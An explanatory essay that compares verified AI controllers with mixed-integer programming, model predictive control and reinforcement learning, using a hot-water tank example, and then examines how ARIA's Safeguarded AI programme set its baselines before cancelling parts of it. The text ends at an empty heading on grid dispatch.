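# How much verified AI controllers add to conventional optimisation and model predictive control

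## The controllers compared, and how to divide the payoff

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach to AI safety in which developers supply an AI system with checkable, quantitative evidence that it will meet a stated safety requirement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the approach. Some of its supporters also expect it to earn money by running electricity grids, supply chains and other infrastructure better than people run them now. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis of a UK research programme, names "existing operations" and "non-certified baselines" as the things for such a system to beat.

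A grid operator or factory that wants to spend less already has options between those two. It can buy optimisation software, a controller that plans ahead with a model, or a machine-learned controller that engineers have tested but nobody has proved safe. If one of these achieves most of the saving, the proof adds only the rest. Dividing a saving among optimisation, learning and the guarantee requires knowing what each method does, which a hot-water tank can illustrate.

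Suppose an electric tank holds water at 55 °C. (Tank figures without a named source are invented, to keep the arithmetic short.) Hot-water use and heat loss will cool the water by 3 degrees in the first hour, 6 in the second and 8 in the third. An hour of heating adds 8 degrees and costs 10 pence in the first hour, 30 in the second and 20 in the third. The water must stay between 50 and 65 °C. Here, "existing operations" means a thermostat that heats in any hour when the water would otherwise drop below 50 °C. It stays off in the first hour and heats in the second and third, which costs 50 pence.

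### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming (MIP) is optimisation in which some decisions are whole numbers, such as on or off. For the tank, let y₁, y₂ and y₃ equal 1 if the heater runs in that hour and 0 if it does not. Let T be the temperature at the end of an hour and d the degrees lost during it. The program is:

minimise 10y₁ + 30y₂ + 20y₃

subject to Tₖ = Tₖ₋₁ + 8yₖ − dₖ, 50 ≤ Tₖ ≤ 65, and yₖ = 0 or 1, for k = 1, 2, 3.

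With these numbers, the lower temperature limit becomes two conditions, y₁ + y₂ ≥ 0.5 and y₁ + y₂ + y₃ ≥ 1.5. The upper limit has no effect.

Most solvers use branch and bound. The solver first drops the whole-number rule and lets each y take any value from 0 to 1. This easier problem, called the relaxation, has the solution y₁ = 1, y₂ = 0, y₃ = ½, which costs 20 pence. The heater has no half setting, but the relaxation allows every workable plan, so none can cost less than 20 pence. Rounding the half up gives a workable plan, which is to heat in the first and third hours for 30 pence. The solver now has a lower bound of 20 pence and a best plan so far, called the incumbent, that costs 30 pence.

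Next the solver branches on the fractional variable, y₃. The relaxation costs 25 pence whether y₃ is fixed at 0 or 1. Every real plan lies in one of those branches, so the lower bound rises to 25. The solver then splits each branch once more. Where y₃ = 1, setting y₁ = 1 returns the 30-pence plan, and setting y₁ = 0 raises the relaxation's cost to 35. Where y₃ = 0, setting y₂ = 1 also gives 35, and setting y₂ = 0 leaves no way to keep the water warm. No branch can cost less than 30 pence, so the search ends. The plan saves 20 pence over the thermostat by moving an hour of heating from the most expensive hour to the cheapest.

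The optimality gap is the proven upper limit on how much better any other solution could be than the one found. In this run it fell from a third, (30 − 20)/30, to a sixth and then to zero, while the incumbent stayed the same. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) separates this proven gap from the true gap, the real distance to the optimum, which is unknown while the solver is running. The tank's true gap was zero from the first rounding onwards, and the rest of the run only proved that the solution was optimal. *Learning optimal objective values for MILP* (2024) notes that solvers typically find the best solution well before they can prove it is the best, so users often stop early. According to *Developing heuristic solution techniques for large-scale unit commitment models* (2025), which deals with scheduling power stations, they set a positive target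 gap and accept any plan within it.

With one on/off decision per hour, there are eight possible plans for three hours. A day divided into ten-minute blocks has 2¹⁴⁴, a 44-digit number. The method is practical only because good bounds let the solver rule out nearly all of these plans without checking them individually, and there is no guarantee that it will do so quickly. *A Comparison of Model-Free and Model Predictive Control* (Biagioni, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) formulates the control of a simulated household water heater as a MIP much like the one above, with an added charge for cold showers and a rule that the heater must stay off for ten minutes once it switches off. The solution times appeared to grow exponentially with the number of hours planned.

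### Model predictive control

The plan above is only as good as its forecast. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly uses a model to plan over a short horizon, applies the first step and plans again. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, give the general problem that the controller solves each time. Slightly simplified, it reads:

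minimise l(x₀, u₀) + … + l(x_N₋₁, u_N₋₁) + V(x_N)

subject to x₀ = s, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), and h(xₖ, uₖ) ≥ 0.

Here, s is the current state, as measured by the sensors, the x's are predicted states and the u's are planned actions. The function f is the model of the plant, l is the cost of one step, and h contains the limits. V is an estimate of what happens after the horizon ends. Without V, a plan tends to finish with the tank as cold as the limits allow, because the step costs don't count the value of warm water left at the end.

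In one cycle on the tank, the controller reads 55 °C, takes the forecast, solves the three-hour program and obtains on, off, on. It applies only the first "on". During that hour someone runs a bath, which cools the tank by 12 degrees instead of the forecast 3, so the next reading is 51 °C instead of the planned 60 °C. The controller discards the rest of the plan, adds a new third hour to the horizon and solves again from 51 °C. Staying off would now leave the water at 45 °C, so it heats during the expensive hour, which the old plan had left off. The forecast error cost money, but measuring and solving again kept the water warm.

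MIP and MPC can therefore be used together. MPC repeatedly solves an optimisation problem, which is a MIP when the decisions include on/off switches. Often the problem is easier. Reyes Premer, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump water heaters*, ran MPC on a tank in an occupied house in Indiana. Their controller chose a temperature set-point, so it needed no whole-number variables. Every five minutes it forecast the household's hot-water use for the next 24 hours, solved a problem with 1,174 variables in about 0.06 seconds, and sent the first planned set-point to the heater. Machine learning supplied part of the forecast, so a "conventional" controller can include learned parts. The controller penalised plans that broke the limits for comfort or for holding back legionella bacteria, but it did not rule them out.

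### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a reward, which for the tank is simply minus the cost. One large family of methods learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future cost of taking action a in state s. After each trial step the estimate moves a little towards what happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[cost of the step + lowest Q in the next state − Q(s, a)]

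Suppose the current estimate for "off at 52 °C just before the evening peak" is 40 pence. The simulated heater stays off, the hour costs nothing, and the tank ends the hour in a state where the cheaper action has an estimate of 50 pence. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the estimate rises to 40 + 0.1 × (0 + 50 − 40) = 41. After enough simulated evenings, the estimated cost of staying off at that point is high enough that the controller heats the tank before the peak. Other methods skip the estimates and adjust the controller's parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, in whatever direction lowers the average cost. In both cases the heavy computation happens in training, and the trained network then turns a sensor reading into an action almost at once.

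Biagioni and colleagues trained two such networks on seven days of simulated demand and tested them on a further week. The networks saw the water temperature, the current demand, the time of day and whether peak prices applied. Both reached a lower average cost than MPC using either an average forecast or several demand scenarios, and they computed actions more than a hundred times faster. MPC with a perfect forecast came close to the true optimum, but only when it looked eight hours ahead. The MPC controllers had an exact model of the tank and of prices, so uncertain demand was what hurt their performance. Seven days in one simulated household is weak evidence for ranking the methods. But in the survey by Reiter and colleagues, most studies with a known model found that MPC did better, by under 4% in two cases and by 16% in another.

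This training produces an unverified learned controller, which people have tested but without proving how it will behave. That may be good enough for a water heater. Biagioni and colleagues remark that a few cold showers are tolerable if the average cost is low, but that the same does not hold for running a power grid unsupervised.

### What a verified controller consists of

A verified AI controller is a learned controller with a checkable proof that it meets a specification, given a formal model of its surroundings. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues list its parts as a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that issues a proof certificate. It helps to count the proof and the program that checks it separately, which makes four parts, all of which apply to the tank.

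The formal model is the same temperature equation, except that the hourly loss d can now be anything from 3 to 8 degrees, with no forecast. The specification is that a tank that starts between 50 and 65 °C stays in that range forever.

The proof requires the heater to be on whenever the water is below 58 and off whenever it is above 60. If the water starts the hour below 58, heating brings it to at least 50 + 8 − 8 = 50 and less than 58 + 8 − 3 = 63. If it starts above 60, leaving the heater off brings it to more than 60 − 8 = 52 and at most 65 − 3 = 62. Between 58 and 60 either action is safe, because the lowest possible result is 58 − 8 = 50 and the highest is 60 + 8 − 3 = 65. Every hour that begins within the limits therefore ends within them, and by induction the temperature never leaves them.

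It remains to show that no input, at any price or time of day, makes the neural network switch off below 58 or on above 60. Testing covers only some inputs, but a network verifier covers the whole range, and if it establishes that no such input exists, the proof is complete. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) divides the work in the same way for much harder systems, into a set of states that the plant never leaves, a condition on the controller that keeps the plant there, and a query to a verifier about the network. The fourth part, the checker, is a separate program that checks each step of the finished proof, so nobody has to trust the training run or the search that found the proof.

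For most machines no one can find the safe set by hand, so researchers look for a barrier certificate. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a function of the state that separates every unsafe state from every reachable one. For the tank, (T − 50)(T − 65) works because it is zero or negative inside the limits and positive outside. For a complicated plant, the function can be a second neural network. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how to obtain a certificate. A learner fits one, and if desired a controller with it, to a finite sample of states. A solver then searches the entire state space for a point where the certificate fails. Any such point is added to the sample and the learner fits again, until the solver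 proves that none is left.

The search takes a lot of computation. In *Extending Neural Network Verification*, Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023) checked small neural networks, with a thermostat among their test cases. Their exact method follows the set of all possible inputs through the network and may have to split it at every neuron, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially. A quicker method follows a single set that is slightly larger than the true one. On eight networks for a hovering drone, with two properties each, the exact method proved nine of the sixteen cases safe, found three unsafe and ran past its 48-hour limit on four. The quicker method took at most about a minute and a half but proved none of them safe. Abate also says scalable solutions are acutely needed.

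The guarantee covers only the proved statement, and it holds only as far as the formal model and the specification are right. The bath took 12 degrees, which is outside the range of 3 to 8, so a verified controller could have let the tank go cold that evening even with a correct proof.

Even a sound guarantee can reduce performance. If the first two prices are swapped, heating costs 30 pence now, 10 in the next hour and 20 in the last. A planner with a reliable forecast heats in the second and third hours, for 30 pence. The verified controller starts at 55, below 58, so it must heat at once in case the loss is 8. Its cheapest option is then to heat again in the second hour, for 40 pence in all. The extra 10 pence is a conservatism cost, which is the performance given up to guarantee a constraint. With the original prices that cost was zero, because the cheapest plan happened to satisfy both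 conditions.

### Guarantees without learning

The proof for the tank does not depend on a neural network. A plain thermostat set to heat below 58 and stay off above 60 has the same guarantee, and its owner can verify it with a short hand calculation.

Conventional optimisation also provides guarantees. When a MIP solver stops at a gap of 1%, no other plan can be more than 1% cheaper under the forecasts it was given. This does not guarantee that the water will stay warm if those forecasts are wrong.

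Ordinary MPC leaves that open too. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) lists the reasons, including differences between model and plant, outside disturbances and errors in estimating the state. The usual remedy is to plan against stricter limits than the real ones, which robust MPC does systematically. The engineer specifies a set of possible disturbances, and the controller shrinks the permitted region by the largest error they could cause. The real limits then provably hold for every disturbance in the set. The theorem in *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) also guarantees that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. The specified set can be very specific. For a two-wheeled balancing robot, *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear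 Quadratic Regulator* (2026) allows for an input error of up to 0.075 volts.

Suppose the tank's hourly loss may exceed its forecast by up to 1 degree. Errors add up, so the lower limit rises to 51, 52 and 53 degrees over the three hours. The 30-pence plan's predicted temperatures of 60, 54 and 54 still meet these limits, so the guarantee adds no cost. If the excess may reach 2 degrees, the limits become 52, 54 and 56. Meeting them requires heating in all three hours, which doubles the cost to 60 pence. *Iterative Learning Predictive Control for Constrained Uncertain Systems* (2025) says that tightening usually harms performance.

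Part of that 60 pence arises because the controller plans as if it will get no more temperature readings. Reiter and colleagues point out that such predictions quickly become unrealistically conservative, and that better versions of robust MPC include their own later corrections in the plan. Such a controller would heat in the expensive second hour only if the water had cooled more than forecast in the first. It could not avoid the conservatism cost in the swapped-price example, however, because that cost comes from the formal model and the guarantee to keep the water above 50 degrees. Given only that the loss lies between 3 and 8 degrees, any controller with that guarantee, learned or not, has to heat when the water is at 55.

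Learning and guarantees can therefore vary separately:

| | No guarantee that limits hold | Guarantee that limits hold, within a stated model |
|---|---|---|
| **Conventional** | MIP schedules, ordinary MPC | Robust MPC |
| **Learned** | Unverified learned controller | Verified AI controller |

The table does not include existing operations, meaning the way the plant runs today. The plant may follow a rule of thumb with no safety proof, or use a controller that is quite easy to prove safe, such as the 58-degree thermostat.

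### Added value

The choice of baseline, the method a controller is compared with, can decide whether the controller appears to save energy. Reyes Premer and colleagues estimated that over the summer their MPC used 37.6% less energy than the same heat-pump tank held at a constant 60 °C. It used 3.9% more than a heater that had back-up electric elements and ran on its factory settings. Compared with that second heater, the MPC cut costs by 22.8% under two-level prices and by 27.9% under hourly prices, though those trials lasted four and five days.

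For an operator deciding whether to buy verified AI, the useful baseline is the best thing that the operator could do otherwise. Added value is the net benefit of a controller over the best alternative that the operator is allowed to use:

added value = total cost of the best permitted alternative − total cost of verified AI

Total cost has to include expected accidents and the expense of the proof.

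The largest benefit of a guarantee is probably permission to deploy a learned controller that a regulator, an insurer or the operator's own engineers would refuse without a proof. A guarantee can also prevent accidents that testing would have missed. And it can justify a smaller safety margin, meaning less of the spare capacity, or of the distance from a limit, that people keep because behaviour is uncertain. Only the part of the margin that no easier method could remove should count as a benefit of the guarantee. The constant 60 °C in the Indiana house was a safety margin against several showers in a row, and MPC removed much of it with a better forecast and no proof.

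These gains have to be weighed against the performance lost to conservatism and the work of modelling and proof. Modelling may be the largest burden. The definition by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues requires a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the safety specification, and for a real plant that means months of expert work before anyone proves anything. The proof takes computation and specialists, and engineers need a new one whenever they retrain the network. A safety filter, a checked component that replaces unsafe actions while the plant runs, avoids some of this work because engineers can change the network behind it without a new proof.

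This example uses invented figures to show how these items combine. A plant costs 100 a year to run under existing operations. The figures for existing operations and for MPC include the cost of accidents that occur under each.

| Controller | Running cost | Expected accident loss | Assurance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing operations | 100 | included | none | 100 |
| MPC | 94 | included | none | 94 |
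| Unverified learned controller | 92 | 1.5 | none | 93.5 |
| Verified AI controller | 93 | 0 | 0.4 | 93.4 |

Before assurance costs, the verified controller saves 7, reducing the total cost from 100 to 93. Paying for assurance reduces the saving to 6.6. MPC alone saves 6, so most of the saving is available without AI. If the regulator forbids unverified learning, the best permitted alternative is MPC at 94, and verified AI adds 0.6. If the regulator allows unverified learning, the best alternative costs 93.5, and verified AI adds 0.1.

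The plant, the controllers and the proof are the same whether or not unverified learning is legal. Where it is legal, the operator can add learning first and the guarantee later. Optimisation saves 6, and learning saves a further 0.5 after accident losses. The guarantee then adds a net 0.1, because it avoids accident losses of 1.5 but raises running costs by 1 and costs 0.4 in assurance. Where unverified learning is illegal, learning and the proof add 0.6 together, but neither adds anything alone, because nobody may switch on an unverified learned controller and the proof needs a learned controller to certify. Any division of the 0.6 between them is therefore a convention.

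On the same figures, verified AI adds at most 0.6. If unverified learning is legal and only its expected accident loss varies, verified AI breaks even at a loss of 1.4. Its added value then rises with that loss until the loss reaches 2. Beyond that point, a sensible operator would go back to MPC, with its payoff of 94, and avoid the accidents without verified AI. The added value therefore stays at 0.6 however bad those accidents might have been.

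Stricter rules can raise the upper limit on the added value. If the regulator demanded a formal guarantee from every new controller, ordinary MPC would be excluded too, and the comparison would be with robust MPC. The operator would have to fall back on existing operations only if no robust MPC were practical, perhaps because the plant is too complicated for its theorems. The added value would come to 6.6, close to the advertised 7, only in that case.

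## The payoff claimed by the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI originally aimed to show that guaranteed-safe AI could justify its cost on real infrastructure. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds speculative research, launched the programme in 2024 with £59 million over four years and David Dalrymple as programme director. ARIA planned to compare verified controllers with other ways of running a grid or a supply chain. It later cancelled the parts of the programme that would have produced that comparison, for reasons that had little to do with either application.

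### The size of the claim

Dalrymple wanted a demonstration by the end of the programme in at least one narrow domain. The candidates were grid balancing, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. An AI controller or decision-support tool would have to improve on existing operations in both performance and robustness, and its full deployment in that domain would need an estimated net present value of billions of pounds. Net present value adds up the benefits from all future years, counting later years for less, so it is much larger than one year's saving.

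Elsewhere in the thesis he asks for domains worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. This is roughly equivalent, because £200 million a year for 20 years has a net present value of about £2.8 billion at a discount rate of 3.5%.

The annual figure is the benefit that would follow "if humanity mastered automated control" of the domain by any method, so an ordinary MPC controller that mastered it would produce the same benefit. When ARIA invited applications to Dalrymple's programme in August 2024, it changed the test to the total value that successful deployment of Safeguarded AI could attain, which again had to be in the billions. That total still includes whatever the operator could have gained from other software.

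ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) illustrates the scale with the £7 billion cost of balancing Britain's power grid in 2022/3, and adds that even small improvements could save a great deal. A saving of £200 million would be just under 3% of that bill. The £7 billion is the cost of balancing the grid, not an estimate of how much better control could save.

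ARIA reasonably used these figures to choose domains with problems large enough to be worth solving. The size of a domain limits how much verified AI could add there, but the actual gain could be anywhere below that limit, including zero.

### The gatekeeper workflow

The programme's central idea is a gatekeeper, an AI system that lets another AI act only within agreed limits. Dalrymple proposes to build the whole workflow from adapted versions of frontier models, the most capable general AI systems. One version works with human experts to write the formal model and the specification. Another searches for a proof and produces a certificate, which a separately verified program checks. A third becomes the controller, after training that makes it easier to verify.

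For the water tank, the modelling AI would read the manufacturer's data and the meter logs, then propose the temperature equation with its hourly loss of 3 to 8 degrees. An engineer would audit that equation. The training loop would produce a network, and the proof AI would look for a temperature and a price at which the network breaks the rule. Any such pair would go into the training data.

For most real systems the guarantee would be probabilistic. Dalrymple's example is an upper bound on the chance that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had the controller done nothing. He also wants a backup controller that takes over whenever the proof for the main one fails. The backup is safe in more situations but does the task less well, so the time it spends running adds to the performance lost to conservatism.

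If AI could write models and proofs cheaply, verified controllers would be much less expensive. Dalrymple was betting that this would make them competitive.

### The baselines

Dalrymple split the programme into three technical areas, each meant to refute a different sceptical objection. One area was to produce the modelling language and proof checker, in answer to the objection that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world.

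The machine-learning area was aimed at people who accept that specification is possible but think a provably safe controller could never be economically competitive. Researchers would train a controller for an important complex system, in simulation, with verified bounds on its behaviour. It would have to outperform "non-certified baselines" and cope better with adverse events.

The applications area was aimed at people who expect the economy to adopt mainstream AI and ignore verified AI. The evidence against their view would be an organisation that kept a verified system running in production.

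"Non-certified baselines" covers an unverified thermostat, an ordinary MPC controller and an unverified learned controller, so a team could satisfy the phrase by beating only the weakest of them. It excludes robust MPC, which is the relevant comparison where a regulator requires a guarantee.

Performance is also an odd test for a certified controller. For a given model and objective, the controllers with a proof are a subset of all the controllers that could run the plant, so the best certified controller cannot outperform the best controller overall. If a certified controller does perform better than another, the other controller may have had a worse model or less training. The gain comes from the guarantee only if the other controller kept a safety margin that the proof made unnecessary. Resilience to adverse events is a fairer test, because the purpose of a proof is to prevent rare failures.

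The August 2024 call has a different mismatch. ARIA sets out to refute the view that guaranteed-safe AI adds nothing of economic value "beyond mainstream AI", but in the next paragraph it promises tools that improve on existing operations. A tool can easily improve on existing operations while adding little or nothing beyond mainstream AI. In the invented plant example above, the verified controller saved 6.6 compared with existing operations and 0.1 compared with an unverified learned controller. Neither comparison is with conventional optimisation, unless the operator already uses it.

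The production test is more informative than it looks, because an operator who could buy any controller and paid in full for the verified one would show that it added value. But ARIA's grants would have covered much of the development, so a deployment might only have shown that the tool was worth having at a subsidised price, and would not have shown by how much it beat the alternatives.

ARIA came closest to asking for a proper counterfactual in June 2025, when it invited bids for the machine-learning work in Dalrymple's programme. Applicants had to propose a metric for each technical objective and measure a baseline with off-the-shelf tools. They also had to predict how the metrics would change through their own work and through general progress in AI. That would have separated the programme's contribution from improvements that would have happened anyway. But the objectives were modelling,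 coherent reasoning, safety proofs and controller training, so a team could have reported excellent results on all four without comparing electricity bills.

### What the selection criteria would have measured

ARIA chose application areas by a list of criteria, some of which could have supported a much better test than the baselines suggest. The most useful criterion is scalability. Dalrymple wanted each domain to offer the same problem at five sizes, labelled n1 to n5. At n1 the problem is almost trivial, and at n2 it is tricky but people can solve it analytically. At n3 it has practical interest, but baseline methods handle it routinely. At n4 it strains what seems practical today, and a workable solution at n5 would be "a game-changer".

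Suppose a team had run four controllers at two of these sizes and found the following running costs. The figures are invented.

| Problem size | Existing operations | Best MIP or MPC | Learned, no proof | Learned, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n3 | 100 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
| n5 | 100 | 97 | 90 | 91 |

At n3 the verified controller saves 6, while conventional software saves 8. If that software was a MIP solver with an optimality gap of 1%, no plan could cost less than about 91 under the same forecasts. The team would then know, before training anything, that better plans from a learned controller could save at most about 1 more than the software already does.

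At n5 the solver can no longer search well enough and saves only 3. The learned controller saves a further 7, and requiring a proof reduces the saving by 1. If the regulator forbids unverified learning, the learned controller can be used only with the guarantee, and verified AI adds 6 over the best permitted alternative. If the regulator allows unverified learning, verified AI has to make up for that lost 1 by preventing accidents. A team that ran only existing operations and the verified controller would have reported savings of 6 and 9, and could not have told these situations apart.

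The ladder could therefore have separated the contribution of optimisation from those of learning and the guarantee if somebody had filled in the middle columns, but ARIA did not require anyone to do so. The August 2024 call keeps the idea of a "curriculum" of problems from simple to complex, but the curriculum is meant to supply test cases to the programme's other teams.

Another criterion, the need for high trust, requires that automation and AI face serious barriers to adoption in the domain because they are not reliable enough. This favours domains where a guarantee could be very valuable, but the right comparison depends on which systems operators reject. If they reject learned controllers but accept MPC, then MPC is the best permitted alternative. The comparison with existing operations is right only if they reject every kind of automation. The criterion groups "automation and AI solutions"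 together, so an applicant could meet it without saying which case applied.

The domain also had to have an existing predictor or controller, so that teams could make quantitative comparisons. Dalrymple describes this as some approximate or costly way people handle large instances today. For a company's scheduling problem, the baseline would be whatever the company already uses, whether that is a MIP solver or a spreadsheet. A well-built MPC or MIP system could therefore serve as the baseline, and some domains would already have had one, but nobody had to build one for the comparison.

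Two further criteria make that omission harder to excuse. The domain had to be known in principle, with solid scientific understanding and adequate measurements, and it had to be predictable in principle. Dalrymple wanted the difficulty to come from the number of moving parts or, as a second choice, from slow computation. These conditions suit formal proof, but they also suit MIP and MPC, which need a model and tend to do well when they have one. ARIA was therefore steering its teams towards domains where conventional optimisation had a fair chance of being a strong competitor.

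The reviewers had to ask whether a proposal was "differentiated" from commercial technology and from work elsewhere. This was a test of novelty, and a new method can still save less money than MPC.

### What the first-phase teams published

ARIA set aside £5.4 million for about ten application teams to do mostly preparatory work in a first phase running to March 2026. Product developers would draft models by hand, collect data, design evaluations and find a route to deployment, while end users would supply the information needed to establish "the baseline of current operations". In a second phase, two to four teams would build working products. The August 2024 call lists the budget for that phase as £8.4 million in its summary and £8.2 million later. ARIA's stretch goal was for an operator to be using one of the products in practice by 2028.

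According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), ARIA funded nine teams, two of them led from Oxford. One of the Oxford projects, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, concerns AI that automates business processes. It uses probabilistic models and PRISM, a verification tool, to evaluate these systems against safety benchmarks. A company could use the results to judge how safe a system is, but not how much money it saves.

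The other Oxford project, SAGEflex, coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the grid. Its home page, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, lists one output with a measured saving, *GradMAP* by Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026). They trained controllers for 1,000 simulated devices and cut costs by about 12% compared with a naive baseline in which batteries sat idle and generators ran at full power. Their other comparisons were all with learned controllers, so the 12% includes whatever an ordinary scheduler would have saved. Training reduced breaches of the voltage limits but did not rule them out, so the 12% does not measure the value of a guarantee.

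A third team, from the start-up HASH, works on supply chains for biological medicines. According to ARIA's page on the programme, by June 2026 the team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the processes they described. In ARIA's interview *HASH* (2026), the founder Dei Vilkinsons explains why the modelling is hard. A supply chain that looks like ten steps may contain 50, with 20 branches and several policies for what to do when something goes wrong. Company data is often messy or incomplete, and it often omits decisions that shape how the chain works, because only experienced staff know about them.

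Vilkinsons argues for guarantees on the grounds that 99% accuracy is enough for a sales tool but not for getting drugs to a hospital before it runs out. This is a reasonable argument for reliability, but a planner using a conventional optimiser would make it too. HASH was running pilots at the time of the interview and gave no measured saving.

A conventional scheduler also needs to know about the 50 steps and 20 branches in the HASH work. Once somebody has written them down in a faithful model, a MIP solver can use that model as well as a verified AI controller can. Some of the saving in a badly documented supply chain may come from finding out how it works, and a company could get that part without machine learning or formal proof.

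SAGEflex seems to be the only one of these three projects with a published cost comparison. It would be unfair to count this as a failure by the other two, because ARIA asked the first-phase teams to prepare for comparisons and left working products to the second phase.

### The change of course

The plan depended on combining two streams of work. A single non-profit organisation would receive £18 million for machine learning and develop the methods for training and verifying controllers. Meanwhile, ARIA would choose two to four application areas in July 2026, and teams in those areas would deliver products or real pilots by the end of 2027.

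In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had stopped the selection for the £18 million award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every frontier model released in the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that many of the abilities the award was meant to fund would arrive soon without it, and that ARIA would more likely than not have selected no team. When a colleague asked why they didn't stop the selection, he quickly agreed that they should.

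The money went instead to the modelling and proof tools, which ARIA wanted to make useful for software, hardware and systems of many AI agents as well as for physical control. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, because power grids and water systems now send data over the internet that once went through dedicated wires, and AI was enabling more people to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. He also expected results to come faster in information technology than in physical industries.

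If general AI systems learn to write models and proofs by themselves, assurance will take less work, which should raise the added value of verified control. But the same systems can also help engineers build a better MPC controller or train a better unverified controller. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger, and the programme had no experiment under way to compare them.

ARIA then dropped the second applications phase. Dalrymple had by then handed over the programme, and ARIA explains on the programme's page that the applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to release AI. Developers would keep the most powerful systems contained and use them to produce narrow, verified tools for the public, instead of releasing a general-purpose chatbot. This made sense only if developers might hold back AI with both civilian and dangerous uses, and ARIA concluded that events had disproved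 that assumption. It judged that guaranteed tools were now most urgently needed in cybersecurity. The existing projects would run to their scheduled end, and a few might be extended.

In a new thesis published in May 2026, Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that the programme also changed because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. The programme would therefore aim to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Ammann still expects verified AI to bring benefits worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year in areas such as grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials. She also expects users to evaluate the programme's results "against existing baselines", but she doesn't specify which ones.

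ARIA did not say in these explanations that the savings had turned out to be small or that conventional controllers were good enough, so the cancellation is not evidence against the original claim. But it ended the planned test before any comparison was made. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, which was supposed to beat non-certified baselines in simulation, before the main award, and never opened the second applications phase, which was supposed to present products to operators. ARIA has repeated the claim of hundreds of millions a year from one thesis to the next without a measurement to support it.

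The value added by verification is easier to judge in cybersecurity. A firewall has no energy costs to optimise and MPC is not an alternative to it, so most of what a buyer of a verified firewall pays for is the guarantee. Ammann can also cite HACMS, an American military research programme, as a precedent. In that programme, formally verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. In 2024 ARIA had left verified software out of its applications call because the AI community already regarded it as possible and valuable.

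By December 2026, ARIA's funding page listed the machine-learning area of Dalrymple's original plan as cancelled. The open call was for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate partner tried to break the software. Ammann has not ruled out another applications call in 2027, the programme's final year.

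## Scheduling power stations and balancing the grid

Grid operators have used conventional optimisation for decades and have published estimates of what it saves. Grid balancing was also one of Dalrymple's candidate domains for verified AI. In much of the United States, a regional operator decides each day which power stations will run the next day. Engineers call this decision unit commitment, and US operators now solve it as a mixed-integer program (MIP).

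### Unit commitment

Many stations take hours to start, so the operator has to choose before it knows what demand will be. Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson (2018), in *On Mixed Integer Programming Formulations for the Unit Commitment Problem*, describe the aim as a schedule that meets forecast demand at the lowest total cost, within the physical and operating limits. For station g in hour t, let u equal 1 if the station is on and 0 if it is off. Let v equal 1 if it starts in that hour, and let p be its output in megawatts (MW). A simplified version of the program is:

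minimise the sum, over all stations and hours, of N(g)·u(g,t) + C(g)·p(g,t) + S(g)·v(g,t)

Here N is the hourly cost of being on at all, C is the cost of each megawatt-hour and S is the cost of a start. The main constraints are these:

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Σ p(g,t) = D(t) | Total output equals forecast demand |
| L(g)·u(g,t) ≤ p(g,t) ≤ H(g)·u(g,t) | A running station stays between its lowest and highest output, and a station that is off produces nothing |
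| −r(g) ≤ p(g,t) − p(g,t−1) ≤ r(g) | Output can change only so much in an hour |
| v(g,t) ≥ u(g,t) − u(g,t−1) | Switching a station on counts as a start |
| u(g,k) ≥ v(g,t) for k = t, …, t + m(g) − 1 | A station that starts stays on for at least m hours |
| Σ [H(g)·u(g,t) − p(g,t)] ≥ R(t) | Running stations keep R megawatts spare |
| −F(l) ≤ flow on line l ≤ F(l) | No transmission line carries more than its limit |

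Real models have separate limits on output in the hours when a station starts or stops.

Three invented stations show why the on/off choices matter. Station A is already running, produces 100 to 400 MW and costs £50 per megawatt-hour. Station B produces 100 to 200 MW at £60, costs £4,000 to start and needs several hours' notice. Station C is a gas turbine that produces up to 100 MW at £120, costs £500 to start and can start within minutes. If demand is 450 MW for one hour, running A and C costs £26,500, and running A and B costs £27,500. If the same demand lasts two hours, A and C cost £52,500 and A and B cost £51,000, so the cheaper choice for the first hour depends on demand in the second.

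Knueven and colleagues say that a typical real scheduling problem covers 36 to 48 hours, hundreds to thousands of stations and up to tens of thousands of lines and connection points. Operators usually include only a small share of the transmission limits, because the full set can make the problem too hard to solve. They may have three hours for the whole process, but they spend much of it checking bids, testing the schedule against a fuller model of the network and computing prices, so they want the schedule itself within 10 to 15 minutes.

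### Dispatch and reserve

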